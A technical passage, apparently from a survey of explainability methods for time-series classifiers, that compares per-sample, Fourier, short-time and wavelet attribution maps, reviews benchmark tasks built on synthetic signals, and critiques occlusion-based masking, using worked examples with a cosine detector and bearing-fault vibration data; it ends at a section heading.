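For the pure cosine at bin 50, the detector outputs 250 and its per-sample scores are ½xₙ², so cₙ is ½xₙ. The amplitude r₅₀ is √1000/2, so r₅₀/√N is ½. The sum in the formula is ½ · Σₙ cos²(…) = 250, so the score of bin 50 is 125. Its mirror image, bin 950, gets the other 125, and all other bins get zero. The 100 equal humps in the per-sample scores are now one nonzero entry, or two if the mirrored half is listed.

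Adding the oscillation at bin 80, three times as strong, ruined the per-sample map but does not change the frequency scores. The factor cₙ still contains only the frequency 50, and its product with a cosine at bin 80 sums to zero over the window. Bin 80 therefore gets a score of exactly zero, although it has the tallest peak in the signal's spectrum. A constant offset appears only in bin 0, which also gets zero. Doubling the sampling rate still leaves the entire total in the same pair.

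Vielhaben and colleagues merge the real and imaginary parts because the split between them depends on when the recording starts. For the detector, the real part scores 125 · cos²β and the imaginary part 125 · sin²β. Starting the recording five samples later, a quarter of a cycle, moves the whole score from the real part to the imaginary part, but the sum stays at 125. The same shift reveals the misprinted sign. With the minus, bin 50 would score 125 · cos(2β), which comes to −125 after the shift. A test on a cosine that starts at its crest would miss the error, because the formula gives the correct score when β = 0.

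On the pure cosine, neither per-sample nor frequency scores distinguish the detector from the energy model. When the bin-80 oscillation is present, frequency scores distinguish them. They attribute 2,250 of the energy model's output of 2,500 to bin 80 and its mirror image, while the detector's scores at those bins are zero.

A compact way to write the general result is

Sₖ = Re(Yₖ · C̄ₖ)

where Cₖ is the Fourier coefficient of the list cₙ and the bar flips the sign of its imaginary part. A bin scores highly only if the signal contains that frequency and the model responds to it. The formula inherits a weakness from per-sample scores. If a network diagnoses "healthy" because the outer-ring rate is missing, Yₖ is zero there, and so is the score of the very frequency whose absence decided the matter. A reference signal that contains the fault frequency would bring it out.

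### Integrated Gradients with complex coordinates

DFT-LRP starts from relevance scores already computed for the samples. Cross-domain Integrated Gradients instead applies Integrated Gradients directly to g, for any invertible, differentiable T. Kechris and colleagues posted the method in May 2025 and published it at ICML in 2026.

The difficulty is that Fourier coefficients are complex while the output of g is real. A real-valued function has no complex derivative in the ordinary sense unless it is constant, so "the slope with respect to zᵢ" needs a definition. Kechris and colleagues write zᵢ = pᵢ + jqᵢ, treat pᵢ and qᵢ as two real coordinates, and add their contributions. With a reference ẑ = p̂ + jq̂, the score is

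Sᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂g/∂pᵢ · (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) + ∂g/∂qᵢ · (qᵢ − q̂ᵢ)] dt

with the slopes taken at the point ẑ + t(z − ẑ). The same score in complex notation is

Sᵢ = 2 · ∫₀¹ Re[∂g/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)] dt

where ∂g/∂zᵢ is shorthand for ½(∂g/∂pᵢ − j · ∂g/∂qᵢ). Multiplying out the bracket and taking the real part returns the first formula. The shorthand, known as a Wirtinger derivative, is convenient because the common deep-learning libraries compute its complex conjugate automatically.

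Completeness still holds because, as in the original method, the bracketed terms add up to the rate at which g changes along the path. The scores therefore add up to g(z) − g(ẑ), which equals f(x) − f(x̂), where x̂ is the reference expressed in samples. This total is the same for any path, including a curved one, although the individual scores depend on the path.

If T is linear, a straight line between two sets of coefficients corresponds to a straight line between the two signals. The network therefore receives the same intermediate inputs as in ordinary Integrated Gradients, and the two methods differ only in how they divide up the change in output. One could save the average gradients from a per-sample run and compute the frequency scores with one more Fourier transform. For a general T, the method needs an inverse transform and backpropagation through that transform at every step of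 the integral, which adds computation.

Kechris and colleagues apply the method to six transforms:

- the Fourier transform
- its short-time version
- a wavelet transform
- independent component analysis, which separates mixed sources
- a decomposition into trend and season
- the complex cepstrum

The cepstrum is the inverse Fourier transform of the logarithm of the signal's Fourier transform. The logarithm turns products into sums, so in principle the cepstrum can separate the train of strikes in a damaged bearing from the ringing of the metal, which are multiplied together in the spectrum. But the transform is not linear, so the path from the reference to the input passes through different intermediate signals than it would in the time domain. The reference also has to be reconsidered, because an all-zero signal has no cepstrum, since zero has no logarithm, and an all-zero cepstrum corresponds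 to a single spike.

The new coordinates make some references easier to build. Kechris and colleagues suggest building the reference by filtering one component out of the signal. Every coordinate outside that component then equals its reference value and scores zero, and the remaining scores show what the component added. The method's guarantees do not cover transforms that discard information. These include envelope analysis of bearings, unless one stores the discarded information.

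### Why a finished heatmap cannot be converted

Taking the Fourier transform of the usual per-sample map gives wrong scores, as in the two-sample model, though it would be simpler. Each per-sample score is the product xₙ · cₙ, so the transform mixes the frequencies of the signal with those of the model's response. For the detector with the bin-80 oscillation present, the transformed heatmap peaks at the frequencies of the misleading ripples in the per-sample map and is zero at bin 50, the only frequency the model uses.

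Dividing by the signal first, as DFT-LRP does, avoids the mixing but loses the slope wherever a sample is zero. Vielhaben and colleagues set 0/0 to zero and add a small constant to the denominator. Subtracting 1 from every sample of the earlier cosine puts its 50 crests at zero. Those samples have the steepest slopes in the window, and all of them drop out of the sum. Bin 50 and its mirror image then together receive 225 instead of 250, and bin 0, the offset that the detector ignores, receives 25. The total is still 250, so checking it would not reveal the error. Integrated Gradients applied to g never divides by the signal and gives the correct 250 and 0. The two methods agree in theory but give different results on signals with many zeros, such as padded recordings.

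In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) trained a network on artificial series that contained a shapelet (a short stretch with a telling shape), a dominant frequency, or both. For a series with both, the per-sample map highlighted the shapelet and the frequency map highlighted the frequency. They point out that transforming the per-sample map would not have revealed the frequency pattern.

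To detect such cases automatically, they borrow the uncertainty principle from signal processing. If a signal of N samples has N_t nonzero samples and N_f nonzero Fourier coefficients, then

N_t · N_f ≥ N

A signal cannot be concentrated in both descriptions. Attribution maps contain few exact zeros, so they use a version that tolerates small remainders. If the largest N_t and N_f entries leave out parts of relative size ε_t and ε_f, the bound becomes

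N_t · N_f ≥ N · (1 − ε_t − ε_f)²

When a per-sample map and a frequency map together violate this bound, they cannot be Fourier transforms of each other. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the maps highlight different features and that a user should see both.

The first half of that conclusion is safe, but breaking the bound shows only that the maps differ. Showing that the network has learned two patterns takes other evidence. For example, adding a single spike of height 100 at sample 0 to the detector's cosine raises the output to 360, because the spike contains a little of every frequency, including 50. Sample 0 now scores 60.6 and no other sample scores more than 0.6, while the frequency map has only its usual two entries. The product N_t · N_f is 2, far below the bound of about 659, yet the model has only ever used one frequency. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may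 lie in the attribution method. LIME broke the bound on most series because it keeps only a few nonzero weights in whatever basis it works in.

Plain slopes never violated the uncertainty principle on any network or dataset tested. The researchers suspect that this is because slopes involve no reference input, but the chain rule gives a firmer reason. For the Fourier transform, the slopes with respect to the frequencies are a Fourier transform of the slopes with respect to the samples, up to scaling and the sign of the imaginary part. The uncertainty principle therefore applies to the two sets of slopes, and they cannot violate it as long as they are kept as complex numbers. Multiplying the slopes by the coordinates breaks this Fourier relationship.

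### Keeping some of the timing

A frequency score covers the whole input window, so it does not show when the frequency mattered. For signals such as speech or recordings of a machine that changes speed, Vielhaben and colleagues extend DFT-LRP to the short-time Fourier transform. This transform cuts the signal into pieces of H samples, each starting D samples after the last, multiplies each piece by a weighting curve w called a window function, and transforms it separately. To recover the signal, one inverts each piece's transform, adds the results where they overlap, and divides each sample n by the total weight Wₙ it received, which must not be zero.

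That inverse is again a linear layer, so the derivation carries over. For piece m and bin k, with i counting samples from the start of the piece and n the matching position in the full signal, the score is

Sₘ,ₖ = (rₘ,ₖ/√H) · Σᵢ (cₙ/Wₙ) · cos(2πki/H + βₘ,ₖ)

Here too the preprint has a minus sign before the phase. Summing relevance over the bins of one piece shows that each sample's relevance is split among the pieces containing it in proportion to their weights. Total relevance is therefore the same for any choice of windows. For each piece's total to also match the relevance of its own stretch of signal, the pieces must not overlap, which in practice means cutting them with sharp edges.

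Cutting a signal abruptly smears each frequency over neighbouring bins. With this spectral leakage, a strong component can hide a weak one at a distant frequency. Windows that fade in and out suppress the distant leakage but make it harder to separate two close frequencies. A shorter length H locates events more precisely in time but also makes close frequencies harder to separate. In the bearing example, the full window gives bins 4 Hz apart. Pieces of 1,600 samples locate an event to within 25 milliseconds, but their bins are 40 Hz apart and each piece holds about two strikes of the damaged outer ring.

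Overlapping pieces also make the description redundant. With half of each piece shared, there are about twice as many coefficients as samples, and more than one rule turns them back into the same signal. Vielhaben and colleagues mention one that weights every piece a second time instead of dividing by Wₙ, which works if the squared weights add up to one, as they do for half-sine windows with 50% overlap. The choice of rule affects the scores even when the signal, the network and its output are identical. For a sample one-sixth of the way into a half-sine piece, dividing by Wₙ gives that piece 37% of the sample's relevance, while weighting twice gives it 25%.

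### Wavelets and other bases

Wavelets preserve timing information without such redundancy. A wavelet is a short oscillation that averages to zero, and the wavelet transform describes a signal using copies of it at different positions and widths. The simplest version, the Haar transform, needs only the operation from the two-sample model. It takes the mean and half-difference of each pair of neighbouring samples, keeps the differences, and repeats this on the means. Early rounds capture abrupt changes, later rounds capture slow ones, and each difference belongs to a known stretch of time.

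Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, place the inverse wavelet transform in front of models for sounds, images and three-dimensional scans. One version of their method averages slopes over several noisy copies of the input, and another uses Integrated Gradients on the wavelet coefficients. They list a few earlier methods, all for images. CartoonX searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that preserves the prediction, and ShearletX does the same with shearlets, which are related functions suited to edges. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) needs no slopes, because it masks regions of the wavelet transform and estimates how much of the variation in the outputs involves each region.

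For time series, *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) computes scores on Haar coefficients at several resolutions, called views, and pools them over overlapping segments. It then uses information from one view to refine the scores in another, and finally searches all views for the most informative features. Kechris and colleagues note that their own method gives the same basic scores within a view when T is the Haar transform.

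In the standard wavelet transform, each wavelet width covers about an octave, the range from one frequency to its double. This is coarse for a model like the cosine detector, because the width alone could not be used to distinguish a detector for bin 40 from one for bin 60. Wavelets are better suited to clicks, steps and bursts, which a Fourier basis spreads over many bins.

Rezaei and Liu add two bases that are unrelated to frequency and mainly change what zero means. The first describes a series by its first value and the differences between successive values, so that zero means "no change". This suits heart traces and movement data, in which inactivity appears as a constant level that may not be zero. The second is for quantities such as power consumption, where zero meant "nothing happening" before the data were rescaled to an average of zero. It subtracts the minimum from every sample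 and stores it as an extra entry. Changing that entry shifts the whole series, so most methods give it a very large score, and Rezaei and Liu leave it out of their maps. The remaining scores are easier to view, but they no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

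## Tests on artificial signals with a known answer

The cosine detector allowed exact checks because its formula is short. A trained network has no such formula, but researchers can create the training signals and choose which property determines the label. If the network then classifies nearly every signal correctly, it has presumably learned that property, and a good map should help a reader identify it.

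### Answers placed in time

In an early test of this kind, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, 2020) made artificial signals with 50 channels and 50 time steps. The known answer was a block of channels and time steps in which they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They combined ten layouts with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets. They kept only networks with an accuracy above 95% and used a range of attribution methods to score all 2,500 values in each signal.

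The maps often picked out the right time steps, but within those steps they gave nearly every channel a high score, whether or not it carried the signal. The network's architecture affected map quality more than the attribution method did. Ismail and colleagues got much better maps with a two-stage procedure. It masks each time step and measures how much all the scores change, then masks single channels within the time steps that mattered, and multiplies the two results.

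Per-sample maps can therefore be wrong even when the answer is localized in time, and a better method that still scores each time step can correct some of the errors. So a poor map on a frequency task does not by itself prove that the time basis is the cause. Single-channel signals make a cleaner test because a method cannot confuse one channel with another.

### Ten tasks with four kinds of answer

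Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, used such signals to compare answers that have a place in time with answers that do not. "Saliency" is another name for attribution drawn as a map, and by "latent" they mean properties such as a dominant frequency. They extended the work in Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi's *What about the Latent Space?* (2023). The signals are sums of sinusoids with some noise, and the ten tasks differ in what determines the label:

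- In tasks 1 to 4 it is the presence of a shapelet that fills a fifth of the signal, at a random position, at the end, in the middle or at the start.
- In tasks 5 and 6 it is the frequency of the strongest sinusoid.
- In tasks 7 and 8 it is the phase.
- In tasks 9 and 10 it is the amplitude of the strongest sinusoid, 1 in one class and 3 in the other.

Tasks 5 to 10 come in pairs, one with a single sinusoid per signal and one with ten. For each pair, the researchers drew the property that distinguishes the classes from a different distribution for each class, and all other properties from distributions the classes share.

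They trained six classifiers. Four were an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), each trained with and without saliency-guided training, a procedure intended to give cleaner gradients. The other two were a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and an LSTM with input-cell attention, which can look back at inputs from several time steps at once. They explained the classifiers' predictions with Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from random subsets of features) and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input). They also used the input-cell attention weights as an importance map.

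*What about the Latent Space?* gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Classifier | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| LSTM, saliency-guided | 82.4 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 91.6 |
| CNN | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| CNN, saliency-guided | 87.2 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| TCN | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100.0 |

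The two LSTMs without attention had not learned the phase tasks at all, so their maps for those tasks cannot show a phase pattern. The plain CNN did poorly on shapelets, as did the TCN to a lesser degree, but one performance figure covers all four shapelet tasks, so a network may have learned some positions and not others.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the maps can mark a distinctive stretch of signal but give no interpretable result when the label depends on frequency, phase or amplitude. The table supports them on frequency and amplitude, where every classifier scored above 90%, so the maps' failure there cannot be blamed on networks that had not learned the task. The evidence that the maps can mark a distinctive stretch is weaker, because it comes from the shapelet tasks, which suit per-sample maps best but which the classifiers learned least well overall.

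The LSTMs have a further problem, which Schröder and colleagues call vanishing saliency. In recurrent networks, the slopes with respect to early inputs tend to shrink towards zero, so a map can be empty where the evidence is, for reasons unrelated to the basis. Schröder and colleagues found the attention version consistently reliable, and they name Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and input-cell attention as the best starting points for methods that would score latent properties directly.

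They advise running several methods and looking at the maps. If one segment stands out, the network has probably learned a shapelet. If nothing readable appears, they suggest plotting a counterfactual, a similar signal from the other class, over the first signal. In the amplitude and phase tasks, this made the difference in the peaks visible. However, one prominent segment doesn't always indicate a shapelet, because a detector for one frequency also produces high scores in a single segment if the signal is loud only there.

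They repeated the test on recordings of damaged bearings from Case Western Reserve University, using three classifiers with accuracies between 98.2% and 99.9%. They present the results as evidence that the problem also arises outside simulations. But for real bearings the known answer is the physics of the fault, and a network can reach 99.9% accuracy without relying on it.

### Four frequencies among many

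Vielhaben and colleagues built a task in which the answer is a set of frequencies. Each signal has 2,560 samples and is a sum of sinusoids with random phases and frequencies below 60 cycles per window. The network classifies each signal by which of the frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53 are present, which gives 16 classes, including one for none of them. A small network with two hidden layers, trained on a million raw signals, reached 99.9% accuracy with faint noise (standard deviation 0.01) and 99.7% with strong noise (0.8).

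A shortcut is hard to imagine here. Loudness might hint at how many target frequencies a signal contains, but it cannot separate "5 only" from "16 only". Vielhaben and colleagues therefore assume that a correct explanation gives positive relevance only to the target frequencies in the signal. Their localisation score is

λ = (relevance of the target frequencies) / (sum of all positive relevance)

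and it reaches 1 when no positive relevance falls elsewhere. For comparison, a map that merely copied the spectrum of 30 equally strong sinusoids, four of them targets, would score 0.13.

In the time domain, the relevance for a signal with all four targets was spread rather evenly over the window. By frequency, it stood on the four targets. The averages over 1,000 test signals were as follows, where "short-time" means the short-time Fourier transform with pieces of the given length:

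| Units scored | LRP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input: faint noise | strong noise | Plain slopes: faint noise | strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, full window | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Short-time, N/2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Short-time, N/4 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Short-time, N/10 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The three methods in the first two columns agree because the network is close to linear, and they give identical scores for a linear model. The table has no row for per-sample maps because there is no correct set of samples to score them against. The comparison between time and frequency in this experiment is based on visual inspection of the plots.

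Even 0.94 may understate the result, because signals of the class "none of them" contain no target frequency, so λ must be near zero for them however good the map is. If the test covered the 16 classes evenly and included that one, the highest possible average would be about 15/16, which is 0.94. The drop to 0.80 comes from small amounts of relevance that add up over more than 1,200 bins containing only noise. When Vielhaben and colleagues ignored these bins, which lie above bin 60, the gap closed.

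Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, repeated the task with a slightly deeper network and a method that needs no slopes. In each of 3,000 rounds, the method removes a random half of the frequencies, converts the rest back to samples and records the probability the network gives to the correct class. A frequency's score is the average probability over the rounds in which it was present. They graded the map for a signal with K target frequencies by counting how many of the K highest-scoring frequencies were targets.

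For a network trained with faint noise, Integrated Gradients and LRP both found 99.1% of the targets and random masking found all of them. For a network trained with strong noise, Integrated Gradients fell to 52.4% and LRP to 63.8%, while masking stayed at 100%. Brüsch and colleagues tested both networks on signals without noise, so the drop must come from the second network or from how the two methods deal with it, not from relevance leaking into noise. Masking still ranked the right bins first, so the network's output did depend on them. A method can therefore score frequencies and still divide the output badly among them.

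Masking produced nearly flat maps, a weakness that a ranking does not show. Their entropy was 7.09 (in natural logarithms), compared with 7.16 for a perfectly even map over the 1,281 bins. Brüsch and colleagues reduced the entropy to 1.17 by setting the lowest 99.7% of the scores to zero. That leaves about four bins, which is also the largest number of targets a signal can contain. A user who does not know how many frequencies matter would have to guess the cutoff.

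### What a shorter window costs

The fall from 0.94 to 0.36 occurs because any description that covers both time and frequency loses precision in frequency as it gains precision in time. For example, two oscillations that complete 16 and 17 cycles in the full window are a whole cycle apart by the end, and the Fourier transform separates them completely. In a tenth of the window they drift only a tenth of a cycle apart, so they look almost the same.

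A piece of H samples taken at F samples per second lasts H/F seconds, and its frequency bins are F/H hertz apart, so its duration multiplied by the bin spacing is always 1.

In the four-frequency task, pieces of length N/10 have bins spaced 10 full-window bins apart, so the 59 possible frequencies fall into about 7 bins. Pieces of length N/4 give about 16 bins, and pieces of length N/2 give about 31. In the shortest pieces, the bin nearest to target frequency 16 also covers frequencies 17 to 24, which the network ignores.

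Sharp window edges also blur the spectrum. Target 53 completes 26½ cycles in half a window, so it falls midway between two frequency bins. Each of these bins gets about 40% of the target's energy, and the remaining 20% or so spreads across the other bins.

The score for plain slopes does not decline. It stays at 0.51 for every length of piece because slopes depend on the network's weights, not on how the signal's energy spreads over the bins. Slopes beat the other methods on the shortest pieces but do much worse on the full window, so this result is not a reason to recommend them in general.

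The task shows only the disadvantage of short windows. Its sinusoids last from the first sample to the last, so there is no timing to discover and the longest window necessarily does best. If each target frequency had been present for only a tenth of the full window, a score for the full window would not have shown when it occurred.

### The two-filter network

Researchers who build a network by hand know what it detects, so they don't have to assume that high accuracy reveals what it learned. Kechris and colleagues built a two-filter network in which one channel passes the 1 Hz signals and the other passes the 4 Hz signals. The network's per-sample importance map showed only regular ripples, while its frequency map had a single peak at the signal's frequency.

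Kechris and colleagues derive the height of that peak for one channel and one sinusoid. If the sinusoid has amplitude a and the filter multiplies its frequency by a gain b, the filtered wave has amplitude ab. The ReLU sets the negative half of this wave to zero, and the channel outputs the average over the whole window, which is ab/π. Every other Fourier coefficient is zero in both the signal and the all-zero reference, so it scores zero. By completeness, the sinusoid's frequency then receives the full ab/π. The height of the peak is thus proportional to the filter's gain, which describes how the channel works.

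The match is exact, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. With a reference of zero, the whole score goes to a lone sinusoid under any model, as it did under both the cosine detector and the energy model. The height of the score equals the model's output, which a user can read without any attribution.

Using both frequencies at once makes the test harder. If the low-pass filter is ideal, its channel does not react to the 4 Hz wave, so the slope for 4 Hz is zero. The frequency map again assigns all importance to 1 Hz, but this time the result reflects the model's filter. The per-sample map gets worse, because multiplying the channel's response by the mixed signal adds ripples at 3, 4 and 5 Hz, none of which the channel uses.

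For the same reason, frequency scores would be of limited use on the tasks of Schröder and colleagues. In the versions with one sinusoid, nearly the whole score would fall on that sinusoid, whether the label depended on its frequency, phase or amplitude. One score per frequency bin identifies which oscillation matters but not which of its properties the network uses. Separate scores for the real and imaginary parts would not identify the property either, because they change with the starting point of the recording.

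### When two measures of correctness disagree

Artificial signals also allow a check on the measures used to evaluate importance scores. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared a measure based on the planted answer with one based on altering the input, which is the usual choice when the answer is unknown.

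Each signal was 150 samples of noise with a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend hidden at a random position. Both classes in a dataset had the same kind of feature, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long (60 samples instead of 30). The four features and two differences gave eight datasets. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. Importance maps were computed in three ways: plain slopes, Integrated Gradients, and occlusion, which records how the output changes when part of the signal is covered.

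The first measure checks whether the highest scores fall inside the planted window. It is rescaled so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The second measure compares the damage to the prediction when samples are replaced one at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. Positive values mean that replacing the high-scoring samples did more damage.

The maps matched the planted answer better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but they scored better for class 0 in six of the eight when judged by how much replacing samples damaged the prediction. The rank correlations between the two measures, computed for each dataset and class, were between −0.18 and 0.29. In one test, a ResNet had to tell weak sine waves from strong ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.17 for the weak class and 0.26 for the strong class on matching the planted answer. On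 damage to the prediction, with random noise as the replacement, it scored 0.55 for the weak class and −0.07 for the strong class.

All but one of the 16 trained networks had an accuracy of at least 90%, so poor classifiers do not explain the conflict. It may arise partly because the planted window is the wrong reference for judging a map. Baer and colleagues note that a network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone, in which case a correct map marks only a few samples and matches a window of 30 or 60 samples poorly. Part of the evidence for class 0 also lies outside any window drawn around the feature, because a short feature differs from a long one in ending sooner, which shows only in the samples after it.

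### How the task settles the answer

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a software package for generating such tests, and its ground truth is always a window in time. In one example, class 0 contains a pulse and class 1 contains a burst of oscillation with a period of 10 samples. An importance map that highlights the burst gets a full score, even if it doesn't show that the burst oscillates.

Baer warns that the network may not use the planted feature, because generating the data can introduce other differences between the classes. In the pulse-and-burst example, a pulse only rises, whereas an oscillation also dips, so a network could tell the classes apart by detecting strongly negative values, without measuring a period. A test of location would not reveal this, because these values lie inside the window.

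The four-frequency task is the opposite by design, and Brüsch and colleagues acknowledge that its salient information is in the frequency domain. A frequency map can therefore succeed on it, but a per-sample map cannot. The result is still informative because the frequency maps could have failed. Even in the right basis, Integrated Gradients found barely half of the targets in one of the networks, although that network made no errors. Neither this task nor the shapelet tasks show how often networks trained on real signals rely on steady frequencies or on shapelets. The artificial series of Rezaei, Halev and Liu, which contain a shapelet, a dominant frequency or both, are closer to a neutral test, because either kind of map can miss something.

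## Deleting samples and deleting frequencies

In the four-frequency task, random masking found every target by removing parts of the signal and recording the output. Many attribution methods work similarly. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, while LIME and Shapley values remove features in many combinations. A learned mask is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that an optimiser adjusts until it finds a small part of the input that preserves the prediction.

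A network that takes 16,000 samples as input always needs all 16,000 values, so "removing" a sample means replacing its value. The score therefore depends on how the model responds to everything the replacement changes in the signal.

### What a deleted sample adds

Setting sample n to zero is the same as adding an impulse, a spike one sample wide with height −xₙ. The Fourier transform of this spike is

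−xₙ · e^(−2πjkn/N)

Deleting sample xₙ changes the coefficient at every bin k by a magnitude of |xₙ|, so it disturbs all frequencies equally, including those the signal did not contain. The disturbance is small for the 1,000-sample cosine at bin 50, because deleting a crest changes each coefficient by a magnitude of 1, while the coefficient at bin 50 has a magnitude of 500.

Blanking a longer stretch has a larger effect because it cuts the wave off abruptly at the edges. If we blank the second half of the cosine, the output of a detector tuned to bin 51 rises from exactly zero to about 26. Under occlusion, the second half would count as strong evidence against bin 51, although the full signal has no content in that bin.

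In bearing data, an added impulse resembles the fault itself, because the signal model of Decker and colleagues also represents each strike as an impulse. A network trained on raw recordings may respond to a sudden jump whatever caused it. The length of the blanked segments can also matter. Programmers often choose powers of two, such as 512 samples, which is also the interval between inner-ring strikes in the invented bearing. Blanking random segments of that length in a recording of outer-ring damage puts artificial jumps only at multiples of 512 samples, where they could suggest inner-ring damage instead. The jumps are large where a cut falls inside a burst and small where the signal is quiet.

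### Double counting and redundancy

For the cosine detector, zeroing sample n lowers the output by

(1 − 1/N) · xₙ²

Deleting a sample at a crest lowers the output by 0.999 out of 250. The drops for all 1,000 samples add up to 499.5, about twice the output. Nearly all of the output comes from products of two samples, and deleting either sample removes the whole product, so the sum counts each product twice. Shapley values avoid this by giving each sample half of the product.

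Deleting samples one at a time can also understate their importance. The function max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 1). Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, although removing both lowers it to 0. Neighbouring samples of a vibration are often interchangeable in this way. A 4,000 Hz resonance sampled 64,000 times a second has 16 samples per cycle, so the neighbours of a missing sample largely determine its value.

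Per-sample scores can be even less informative when they measure changes in a classifier's final probability. Suppose a classifier is almost certain of a fault whenever the detector's output exceeds 100. Deleting any one sample of the cosine leaves the output at 249 or more, so every sample scores close to zero. Bringing the output below 100 takes more than 190 deletions, even starting with the crests and troughs.

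### What to put in the gap

A sample deleted by setting it to zero is indistinguishable from a real zero, and a vibration signal passes through zero thousands of times a second. Like gradient times input, deletion assigns no importance to samples at zero crossings, because replacing a zero with zero changes nothing. Setting a whole stretch to zero makes the signal resemble that of a quiet machine, which may push a network's output towards "healthy".

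Researchers have proposed several other replacements. *ARTA* (2026), a method for testing and training anomaly detectors, fades masked values towards the sensor's average to avoid artificial jumps. But the average of a vibration signal is close to zero, so this is nearly the same as blanking. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how SHAP draws the missing values from the data. This adds impulses of random height, because a drawn value may not fit the wave around it.

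Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ShapeX*, point out that replacing a stretch with zeros or averages often causes abrupt changes at its boundaries. They instead draw a straight line between the values at the stretch's two ends. This removes the jumps, but the slope still changes abruptly at each end. Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, draw a random smooth curve that matches both the values and the slopes at the ends.

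Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, build the replacement from neighbouring samples. One of their versions turns a sample xₙ with mask weight mₙ into

mₙ · xₙ + (1 − mₙ) · μₙ

where μₙ is the average of the samples around n. An optimiser then looks for weights that keep the model's output close to the original while only a chosen fraction of them is near 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar want the replacement to reflect context. They give the example of a trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak, which no single price can reveal.

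The length of the averaging window determines what this method deletes. At a crest of the bin-50 cosine, where one cycle lasts 20 samples, a 3-sample average returns 97% of the original value, so the "deletion" removes almost nothing. A 21-sample average returns about −5%, so it removes nearly the whole oscillation. Averaging over time is a low-pass filter, which removes fast oscillations and keeps slow ones. A mask over time with this replacement therefore already deletes frequencies, though the user sees only time points.

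### Scoring segments instead of samples

The usual way to address the weaknesses of scoring single samples is to score longer stretches. People can recognise the shape of a stretch, and removing all of it at once avoids the problem of redundancy among its samples. Two recent methods find these stretches in different ways.

*InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the signal into short equal segments and adds up the Integrated Gradients scores within each. It then merges neighbouring segments step by step, choosing from all possible merges the one that makes adjacent segments most different in shape, provided that it does not reduce faithfulness. It measures faithfulness by reversing the highest-scoring segment in time and recording how far the probability of the true class falls.

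They compared this method with LIMESegment, an adaptation of LIME to segments, on 12 public datasets with five network architectures. Their method had higher faithfulness on all 12, for example 0.78 against 0.33 on pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown. Some of this advantage is built in, because the merging procedure uses the same measure as the comparison. But LIMESegment also has real weaknesses. With three segments, there are only 2³ = 8 ways to switch them on and off, so a sample of 100 variants consists mostly of duplicates. If all the variants fall into one class, every segment scores zero.

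Reversing a segment is also a poor test for periodic signals, because it keeps the segment's frequencies and changes only their phases. The first 501 samples of the bin-50 cosine are the same in both directions, so reversing them would leave the detector's output at 250 and suggest that half of the signal was irrelevant.

Implet starts from per-sample scores produced by any attribution method and looks for runs in which they are high. For a run from sample l to sample r, Meng and colleagues compute

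Σ |wᵢ| + 0.1 · (r − l + 1)

where wᵢ are the normalised scores, and they require a total of at least 1. The second term favours longer runs. As printed, the formula can only grow with length, so the search would always return the longest run allowed, half of the series. Since they report runs of only three samples on the Chinatown data, their program presumably uses a different rule. A further step groups runs with similar shapes and scores, and presents one typical run for each group.

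Implet's results make sense when the classes differ in shape. In recordings of people drawing a gun or pointing a finger, it marked the raising and lowering of the hand. On the Chinatown data, it marked the hours from 1 to 6 a.m., when weekends are busier than weekdays. It did poorly on FordA, a set of engine recordings in which the classes differ in frequency. Removing all the marked runs at once, instead of one at a time, helped with some attribution methods on one of the two networks. Meng and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind have difficulty with frequency features.

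The same problem occurs with the cosine detector. If we divide the window into ten segments of 100 samples, each segment receives an Integrated Gradients total of 25, and blanking any one of them lowers the output by 47.5. By both methods, all ten segments are equally important, and their scores don't show what the model measures.

For a damaged bearing, segments do correspond to real events, the bursts. But in the standard signal model, a burst from the outer ring can look exactly like one from the inner ring, and only the interval between bursts distinguishes them. A segment with only one burst does not contain that interval. Blanking one of the 19 bursts in a window leaves 16 of the 18 intervals intact, so the network can still recognise the fault and the burst gets a low score. Blanking every second burst halves the strike rate from 75 to 37.5 Hz, which matches neither fault. A segment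 long enough to hold two bursts would contain the interval, but its score would not show whether the model used the interval or the bursts' shape. Chen and colleagues note that attributions in the time domain often capture only when the impulses occur.

### Random frequency masks

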